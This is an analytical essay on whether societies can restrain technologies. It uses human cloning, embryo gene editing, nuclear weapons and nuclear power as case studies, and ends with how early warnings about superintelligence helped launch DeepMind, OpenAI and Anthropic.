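Several people have claimed to have cloned a human. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never let independent scientists test her DNA. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, also said they had tried, but neither produced proof.

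For much of the period, though, cloning a person might not have worked. The method used to clone Dolly is harder in primates than in sheep. Scientists first obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo in 2013, and a Chinese team reported the first monkeys cloned by this method in 2018. The team's two surviving monkeys came from fetal cells, and the two it made from adult cells died within days. Anyone who tried to clone a person in 2000 would have needed many eggs and surrogate mothers, and could have expected miscarriages and sick or dying infants.

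That risk was also one of the main reasons doctors and legislators wanted a ban, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from technical difficulty and how much from restraint. The ban also made the technical difficulty harder to overcome, since nobody could improve the method by practising on human pregnancies. But cloning is weaker evidence against the absolute version of the inevitability argument than people tend to assume. If the absence of human cloning counts as restraint only once the technology was likely to work, there is clear evidence of restraint for perhaps the last eight years, not the last thirty.

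### Editing embryos

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo so that the child can pass the change on to later generations. Doctors already edit the DNA of patients' other cells, but patients don't pass those changes on to their children. Much of this work uses CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point so that the cell changes the sequence as it repairs the cut.

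Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains how CRISPR might work in an embryo and what can go wrong. A technician injects CRISPR into the egg along with the sperm. Sometimes CRISPR cuts the DNA in the wrong place, or the cell repairs the cut badly. It may also change some of the embryo's cells and miss others, leaving a mosaic of cells with slightly different DNA. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before starting a pregnancy, so it can't be sure the rest are sound.

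In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed at a summit in Hong Kong that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A third child was later born to another couple. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent transmission from fathers by washing their sperm, so the children bore the risks of editing for little medical benefit.

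Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and He's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Chinese guidelines had already forbidden what he did but carried no specific criminal penalty. In 2021 the government made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

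He Jiankui's disgrace has since lessened. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, a Bulgarian retelling of a January 2026 New York Times interview, reports that he lives in a government-backed research centre near Beijing, in a flat that an unnamed sponsor provides. The authorities have taken his passport, but he says a state-funded medical academy recently offered him a job. He also says he now experiments only on mice.

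### The calls for a halt

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in the journal Nature for a moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited eggs, sperm or embryos, but not on laboratory research. They included Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause on recombinant DNA in 1974, and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They suggested a halt of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself, provided that it gave public notice and its society broadly agreed.

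No treaty came of it. In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Their statement has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*), but they hope that legislatures will use it as guidance. They repeated the call that November, when companies had begun to say that the technology was ready (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

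These organisations represent people who develop gene therapies for patients after birth. A scandal over edited babies could damage that business, and cheap embryo editing might one day undercut it. The organisations would therefore give up less by a halt than Berg's group did in 1974, though that doesn't make them wrong about the risks.

### The companies

The second call came as businesses were forming to do what it opposed. The table shows their status in October 2026, based mostly on a Financial Times report that the Chinese site 凤凰网 summarised in *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026).

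| Company | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Closed in late 2025 when it could not raise more money |
| Manhattan Genomics | Closed after its founders disagreed about where to operate; returned its investors' money |
| Preventive | Has raised nearly $30 million, including from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase |
| Origin Genomics | Founded in March 2026 by Cathy Tie, previously of Manhattan Genomics; testing its editing tools in the laboratory |
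| Nucleus Genomics | Sells embryo screening for $9,999 and pays for editing research at Columbia University |

None of them has announced a pregnancy. Preventive says it will first find out whether editing can be safe. But *Genetically engineered babies are banned*, a November 2025 Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, reported that Preventive's executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Tie told NPR in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the American ban.

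### What has held the line

Seventy countries outlaw embryo editing or bar it by limiting funding, according to Fortune (2025). The American ban is a rider of roughly 100 words that Congress has attached to its spending bills for about a decade. It stops the FDA from considering any trial that involves edited embryos, and nobody can legally run such a trial without the FDA. In May 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of a draft bill, but the full committee put it back within weeks. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" and bought time for discussion.

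The companies' interest in working abroad shows that such laws matter. Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports that Bootstrap Bio considered starting pregnancies in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, partly to avoid American rules. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. These moves would be ordinary leakage, in which restricted work shifts to countries with looser rules. But as far as anyone knows, no clinic in a permissive country has produced an edited baby, so law can't be the only obstacle. Law can't be the only obstacle to human cloning either, since no federal statute forbids it in the United States.

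Lack of money is another obstacle, and the law makes it worse. The founder of Bootstrap Bio said few investors understood the technology or how it would make money. A founder of Manhattan Genomics thought uncertainty about regulation could put investors off, and a partner at one venture capital firm said his firm was staying away for ethical reasons, according to 凤凰网. A separate federal rule bars public funding for research on human embryos. The Broad Institute, a private organization that licenses several of the main CRISPR tools, also forbids its licensees to use them to make heritable changes in people.

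Fear of disgrace probably deters university scientists, who have careers to lose, but He Jiankui's case shows it does not deter everyone. Nobody is known to have repeated his experiment since his conviction. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to, and Russia's health ministry replied that it was too early. We can't tell whether prison, professional contempt or the state of the science has mattered most, because all three discouraged imitators at the same time.

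Safety is the obstacle changing fastest. Newer methods rewrite DNA without cutting both strands. Undark reports that one of them made unwanted insertions and deletions in fewer than one in 500 edits in ordinary body cells. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia edited early human embryos with notable precision, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. Estimates of when the technique will be safe vary widely. A fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive said in June 2025 that it was three to five years from being ready, while the three professional organisations expected the necessary research to take much more than a decade. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) still gives unproven safety as one of its main reasons for waiting.

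They also cite a lack of medical need. Parents who risk passing on a disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. They need editing to have a healthy child who is genetically their own only if every embryo will inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders found that this probably applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year, compared with about 96,000 births through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 2023. Start-ups have suggested that editing could eventually cost about $5,000 per embryo. If each of a dozen births required ten embryos, the total would be $600,000 a year, too little to justify an investment of $30 million.

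Investors must therefore be counting on other customers. Some will be couples for whom screening works badly. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, whose years of IVF had produced one embryo without the cancer mutation that runs in her family. That pregnancy ended in miscarriage. The couple have invested in Origin and given it three embryos with the mutation for research. Other customers may want taller or cleverer children. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry, the co-founder of another biotechnology company, showed a slide stating that heritable editing was "only for enhancement", because screening already dealt with nearly all serious disease. Tie says that Origin has no interest in enhancement.

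The history of IVF suggests how much demand matters. Like cloning and embryo editing, IVF alarmed many people, and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund its inventors in 1971. But many couples could not have children without it, and clinics spread quickly after the first healthy baby was born in 1978. Cloning never had a comparable group of people waiting for it, and embryo editing has only a small one. That group would grow if editing could reliably improve intelligence, but experts doubt that it can because so many genes are involved.

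### What the public wants

Public opinion on editing is very different from opinion on cloning. In a 2026 Ipsos poll of 8,688 people in Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, support for editing severe or life-threatening conditions out of embryos intended for pregnancy ranged from 46% in Italy to 55% in the Netherlands, according to ESHRE's *European survey reveals broad support for fertility care*. None of the four countries allows such editing. In 2018, most Americans accepted editing for a baby's health but thought editing for intelligence went too far, according to The Catholic Spirit's *Pew*. He Jiankui cites a Chinese university's survey with a similar result, but he is not a neutral source.

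These answers are not very firm. A 2020 survey of 20 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that majorities in every country favoured using gene editing to treat a baby's serious disease. In 16 of them, majorities also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *HGE Topline Report* (2026) describes American attitudes as uncertain and ambivalent.

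People may also act differently from how they say they would. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* (2026) describes a study of more than 2,000 people in the United States and China. Most were less comfortable with testing embryos for low IQ than for disease. When the researchers showed them test results and asked them to choose an embryo, this difference largely disappeared. The choices were hypothetical, and people who avoid a low IQ would not necessarily pay for a high one. But the study suggests that the taboo on enhancement could weaken once clinics offer it.

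The law on cloning matched what nearly everyone wanted. But in several countries, the law on editing embryos to prevent serious diseases is stricter than public opinion, so current opinion can't be what keeps the bans in place there. They are better explained by specialists' advice and by how few people base their vote on embryo editing, which gives legislators little reason to reopen the question.

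Great-power rivalry doesn't explain the differences between countries either. China wants to lead the world in biotechnology and has let hospitals test some new gene therapies on patients without approval from its national drug regulator. After a child died in one such trial, the authorities dismissed two researchers (The Straits Times, *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*). Yet China punishes implanting edited embryos more explicitly than the United States does. Neither government seems to fear that the other will gain an advantage from edited babies.

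### Whether slow returns explain the restraint

Barnett and colleagues think the benefits of cloning would be slow to arrive. That would explain that lack of fear, but it would also mean that one generation of restraint proves little. If a government cloned its best physicist today, the clone would not become a physicist until the 2050s, if at all. Gene editing involves the same delay. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped organise the Berkeley meeting, hopes that a more intelligent generation might be better able to save humanity from AI, but a child edited in 2027 would not turn twenty until 2047.

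This explains why states have not raced, but individuals can gain much sooner. A clinic would collect its fee at once, and parents would have their child within a year. Pet owners already pay tens of thousands of dollars for a cloned dog. Hurlbut expects families to compete, with parents reluctantly editing their children because others are doing so. According to the Mechanize founders, a quick private reward should defeat a ban. Embryo editing offers something closer to that kind of reward, but only three gene-edited children are known so far.

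Defenders of inevitability can correctly reply that embryo editing isn't safe yet, so nobody has had to turn down a reliable method. If the new methods prove safe within ten years and the bans survive, that will be much stronger evidence of restraint than anything in the record now. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, distrusts the start-ups but already thinks they can't be stopped. He may be right that companies will keep forming, but two of the first three closed without announcing any scientific breakthrough.

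Superintelligence differs from human cloning and embryo editing in ways that make restraint harder. A company can't sell embryo editing until the technique works on people, whereas an AI company can sell each model and spend the income on developing a more capable one. Armies can also use those models within months rather than decades. Breaking the rules is also more dangerous with superintelligence. He Jiankui harmed or endangered three children when he broke the rules on embryo editing, but other scientists' restraint largely held. If a single developer built an uncontrollable superintelligence, nobody might be able to restore restraint afterward.

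The case shows that rival countries can keep similar limits for years without a treaty, and that a short clause in a spending bill can discourage investors as well as doctors. But Congress adopted that clause around 2015, when no company depended on edited embryos for its income. A similar limit on AI would have to overcome opposition from companies that already have customers and investors, and much to lose.

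## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Unlike human cloning, nuclear weapons could determine whether a country loses a war, and no other weapon can replace them. By the Mechanize founders' reasoning, attempts to restrain nuclear weapons should therefore fail. Nuclear reactors rely on the same physics but have substitutes such as coal and gas, so comparing reactors with weapons shows how much substitutes matter.

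### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In December 1938 scientists in Germany split the uranium nucleus by hitting it with neutrons, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might power or destroy a city. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February 1939, proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission did release neutrons.

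*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened next from letters, telegrams and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered Szilard's idea with "Nuts!" But in March he agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues, and the Columbia group asked the journal Physical Review to hold back its papers. Under Szilard's plan, scientists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results in manuscript. Leading British physicists and a rival team in Washington promised their support.

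Joliot's team refused. They disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing money for work on nuclear energy if others published first. They had also seen an American news report that wrongly suggested the main result was already public. (Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* instead.) On 22 April 1939 the team published their estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments.

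The second attempt at secrecy worked better. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons and so was suitable for building a reactor. A Columbia administrator persuaded Fermi to keep the result secret. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to withhold a paper describing what turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. By the summer the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them. The American government took no part in these efforts. The Physical Review published the withheld studies in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

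Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but a German physicist realised in 1941 that impurities had probably spoiled Germany's measurement, and the army seems to have judged pure carbon too expensive. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

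Szilard's effort shows that a few scientists can slow their rivals when the field is small and nearly all its papers pass through a few editors. It also shows how strong competitive pressure can be, since the first agreement failed because a single team refused. The secrecy was never meant to prevent the bomb entirely, and most of the physicists who kept quiet later helped build one.

### The Baruch Plan

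After the war the American government considered giving up its monopoly on atomic weapons. A group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its physicist, proposed an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make them worldwide. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the advisers relied more on this ownership than on inspections. The plan resembled the Geneva proposal to put all civil aircraft under a single corporation, and met similar distrust.

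In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, which added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that countries should first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to verify compliance. Each side's proposal left the other exposed. Baruch's would let the United States keep its bombs while inspectors toured Soviet factories, and Gromyko's would require it to give them up without knowing what the Soviet Union was building.

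Neither government changed its position in six months of debate. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians still argue over whether Baruch's insistence on punishment ruined a real chance of agreement. It probably didn't, because the Soviet bomb project was already well under way, and a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. This is evidence for the conditional version of the inevitability argument, since each government refused to stop without proof that the other had.

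### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had the bomb (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). By 1975 the number was six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but called it peaceful. In 2026 it is nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release from the Swedish research institute SIPRI.

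The gap between the 25 nuclear-armed countries Kennedy warned of and today's nine exaggerates what policy achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty and had reason to stress the danger, and many countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one. The programmes that governments started and then abandoned are better evidence of what policy achieved. By most counts, around thirty countries at least explored building a bomb, and ten built one.

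The main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

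Four countries show how differently a programme can end.

| Country | How far it got | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Did weapons research from 1945 and could probably have built a bomb in the 1960s | Opposition in the governing party and among the public; cost to the rest of the armed forces; hope of American help in a war |
| South Korea | Arranged in the 1970s to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium | The United States threatened its reactor loans and the alliance itself |
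| Taiwan | Worked towards a bomb from the 1960s to 1988 | American pressure, which succeeded fully only after a senior Taiwanese scientist informed the CIA |
| South Africa | Built six bombs | The war in Angola and the Cold War were ending, and the government wanted to end its isolation before handing over power |

Sweden was the only one of these countries where the public mattered much. Polls in the late 1950s found more Swedes for the bomb than against it. But the women's organisation of the ruling Social Democrats had come out against it in 1956, campaigners followed, and the prime minister, Tage Erlander, put off the decision to keep his party together. This gave opponents ten years to change people's minds. By the time Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, a large majority opposed the bomb, and the delay became a permanent refusal. In South Korea and Taiwan, military governments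 made the decisions in secret, and voters had no say.

These cases also complicate the claim that nothing can substitute for a nuclear weapon. For South Korea, an American promise of protection was a substitute, and the United States could threaten to withdraw it. Most of the countries that went ahead and built the bomb lacked a protector they trusted. Pakistan feared India, and it advanced quickly with leaked centrifuge designs, which the engineer A.Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. But such a guarantee works only because the protector has the bomb. A similar bargain might limit how many countries build a superintelligence, but at least one country would still need to have one, so it would not help people who want none to be built.

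The guarantee also needs to stay believable. A SIPRI researcher told DW that Sweden and Finland, long known as supporters of nuclear disarmament, have drastically changed their nuclear policies since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. Neither country is building its own bomb.

### Why inspectors could check

Inspection is possible because a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, together called fissile material, and both are very hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the useful form. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bomb designers prefer about 90%.

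The IAEA assumes that a country could make a bomb from 25 kg of uranium-235, which is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Natural uranium is 0.71% uranium-235. If the enrichment plant's waste still contains 0.3%, each kilogram of product requires (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.71 − 0.3), or almost 220 kg of natural uranium. One bomb therefore takes about six tonnes of natural uranium, and enriching it takes a hall full of centrifuges. A plutonium bomb requires a reactor, which gives off a lot of heat, and a heavily shielded plant to extract the plutonium.

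Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a small number of mines, reactors and enrichment plants. They weigh the material, compare it with the operator's records, seal containers, install cameras and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared enrichment. This accounting is easier because fissile material can't be copied. Advocates of monitoring AI chips hope to use the same approach, though a trained model can be copied in minutes.

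The inspection system has weaknesses. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme close to sites they had been visiting, and the IAEA then asked countries for wider access. A country that has enriched uranium for civilian reactors has also done about 70% of the work of enriching it to bomb grade. Inspectors can't stop a country from going further. They can only warn other governments, which have to decide what to do. Inspectors reported for years on Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants in June 2025, they could no longer verify where it was.

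### Fallout and the test ban

The public had more influence over nuclear testing. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far larger than its designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat. The crew fell ill, and one man died within months. Over 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

Americans began to worry about their own milk because nuclear tests released strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium and stores in bones and teeth. In December 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began the Baby Tooth Survey, which asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth with details of when and where each child was born. By 1970 they had collected about 300,000 teeth. The first results, which the physician Louise Reiss published in 1961, showed strontium-90 increasing in children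 born in the early 1950s. That November, about 50,000 women in dozens of American cities went on strike from their jobs and housework to protest against nuclear testing.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, partly because President Eisenhower worried about world opinion. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

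There is good evidence that concern about fallout influenced the treaty. Kennedy spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood when he explained it on television in July. The treaty also banned the tests that frightened people and allowed the rest. But Kennedy had other reasons. At his March press conference he talked mainly about the spread of the bomb and mentioned contamination almost as an afterthought. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both leaders keener to agree on something. Leaving out underground tests also let the negotiators avoid a dispute over inspections, since the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets would accept only three. Tests in the air didn't require inspections because other countries could detect them from a distance.

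Kennedy's administration shaped public opinion on nuclear testing as well as responding to it. Early letters to Congress were heavily against the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, so Kennedy's staff worked with campaigners to organise public support, and by September polls showed strong support for the treaty.

The treaty changed how countries tested nuclear weapons but did not reduce testing. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests underground after signing. France, which did not join, tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980. Even so, strontium-90 in children's teeth fell steeply after 1963. The treaty did less to stop the spread of the bomb, partly because a simple bomb doesn't need a test. The United States had never tested the design of the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six bombs without a confirmed nuclear test.

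### The freeze movement

In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side checking on the other. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York in support of a freeze. The idea was simple enough to put on a ballot, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that held a statewide vote. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour.

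No nuclear freeze followed. President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 of 50 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Polls had found that around 70% of Americans liked the idea, but few of them chose a candidate because of it.

Yet in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than 80% from its peak of around 70,000 in 1986. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan into negotiating and encouraged Gorbachev. The political scientist Beth Fischer puts more weight on Reagan's own fear of nuclear war, which grew in late 1983 after a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Others credit Gorbachev, or the American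 arms build-up that the movement was trying to stop.

Reagan's softer tone dates from January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't fully explain it. Wittner's and Fischer's accounts both fit that timing. They also overlap, since Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched, had left him "greatly depressed". The movement probably made it easier for Reagan to negotiate and harder for him to refuse, but it would have achieved much less without Gorbachev.

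### Arms control in 2026

The agreements that followed have mostly ended. New START, the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to keep to the limits.

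Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refuses to join, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Thomas DiNanno, an American arms control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China now has about 620 warheads, by SIPRI's estimate, and is adding to them faster than any other country. An agreement between two rivals is hard to keep once a third is catching up, and any agreement between the two leading AI powers could face the same problem.

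The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start talks quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

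So far the number of nuclear-armed countries hasn't grown, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in a year. The limits of the past fifty years depended on governments renewing agreements, paying inspectors and talking to their rivals, and those limits weakened when governments stopped doing these things.

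### Voters against reactors

Nuclear power is a different test, because companies were ready to sell reactors and many governments wanted them. In November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to start up a reactor it had finished building at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. Just over 50% voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Some conservatives may have been voting against the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost. Kreisky stayed in office, but parliament banned nuclear power, and the plant has never run.

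In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, large majorities of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side in three referendums on subsidies, the siting of plants and projects abroad. Politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power itself and closed the country's last reactors by 1990. When Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to build new reactors, 94% of voters rejected the plan in a referendum in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

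In Germany, protesters occupied a building site at Wyhl in 1975, and the reactor planned there was never built. A government that included the Greens agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then shut the oldest ones within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Later that month her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. This is one of the clearest cases of voters changing a government's policy on a technology.

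France and China kept building reactors. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government approved dozens of them without a vote in parliament, and nuclear power now supplies about two-thirds of the country's electricity. France also had many protesters, one of whom died at a demonstration in 1977, but it held no referendum on nuclear power, and few local authorities could refuse a permit. China has more reactors under construction than any other country, but its government stopped approving new ones for more than a year after Fukushima and has still not allowed any to start far from the coast. In 2013 street protests in the southern city of Jiangmen led officials to cancel a plant for making nuclear fuel.

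Public opposition explains less in the United States. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and orders had already collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and interest rates and building costs were rising. Protests and new safety rules added to those costs, but nobody has been able to say exactly how much.

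### The argument from substitutes

Differences between countries mostly support Barnett and colleagues' view that governments could restrict nuclear power only because it had substitutes. Austria got most of its electricity from hydropower, and Germany had plenty of coal. France had little coal, oil or gas of its own and built reactors.

Italy and Japan fit less well. Italy also lacked fuel, yet it gave up its reactors and has since relied on imported gas and on electricity from its neighbours, much of it from French reactors. Japan drew about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power before Fukushima, but it ran no reactors from September 2013 to August 2015 and paid tens of billions of dollars for extra imported fuel. So voters and governments will sometimes accept an expensive substitute when they are frightened enough. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated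 that Germany's closures also caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from the air pollution of the coal plants that ran instead.

A substitute therefore makes restraint easier, but it doesn't determine whether people choose it. Germany, France and Britain could all burn coal, but made different choices about nuclear power. Restraint has been possible with nuclear weapons even though the substitutes are much worse, but it required inspections, alliances and threats. For superintelligence, much depends on whether people would accept less capable AI systems as a substitute and how much they would give up to avoid the danger.

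That willingness to pay can fade. Energy prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, governments want to cut carbon emissions, and technology companies need electricity for data centres. In 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law, the Italian cabinet approved a bill to allow new reactors, and Trump ordered American regulators to speed up licensing. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner is restarting. In January 2026 the company that ran Fukushima restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum three months later, about three-quarters of voters wanted to restart it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

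German public opinion had turned against the nuclear phase-out earlier, but the policy didn't change. When Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the closure was a mistake and 34% thought it was right. By then the operators had spent a decade preparing to shut down, staff were retiring, and no new fuel was on order. In October 2025 engineers blew up the two cooling towers at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Bavaria.

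## Open letters, polls and what followed them

People were arguing about superintelligence long before anyone could say how to build it, whereas opponents of nuclear power were fighting companies that already knew how to build reactors. Some of the people who took the danger of superintelligence most seriously later founded or funded the companies now trying to build it.

### How the warnings helped to start the race

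Eliezer Yudkowsky has been writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines since the early 2000s. In 2010, according to DT Next, he introduced the venture capitalist Peter Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, a new AI company in London, and Thiel became an early investor. Shane Legg, one of the founders, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

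Google's lead alarmed other people. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December. Altman's email became public years later, when Musk sued the company. OpenAI has published a message from February 2016 in which Musk said that DeepMind's chance of succeeding rose every year. Three days after sending it, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told a colleague to pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

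In 2023 Altman said Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and suggested that he had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, although Yudkowsky had spent most of the preceding years trying to persuade people not to rush.

Anthropic has a similar history. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly to give more weight to safety. They defend building some of the world's most capable models by arguing that powerful AI is coming regardless, so developers who worry about it should be among the leaders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long feared superintelligence, led Anthropic's first large funding round and had earlier invested in DeepMind. In 2023 he signed a letter asking all such companies to pause for six months.

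Altman's reasoning in 2015 depended on the claim that AI was inevitable. If he had thought that people could stop it, his worry about Google would have been a reason to call for rules rather than to compete. Fisher and Severini argued that belief in an inevitable AGI helps to bring it about, and the email is unusually direct evidence for their argument. But it is only one man's account of his own motives, written to a rich man whose help he wanted, and both men could also expect fame and influence.

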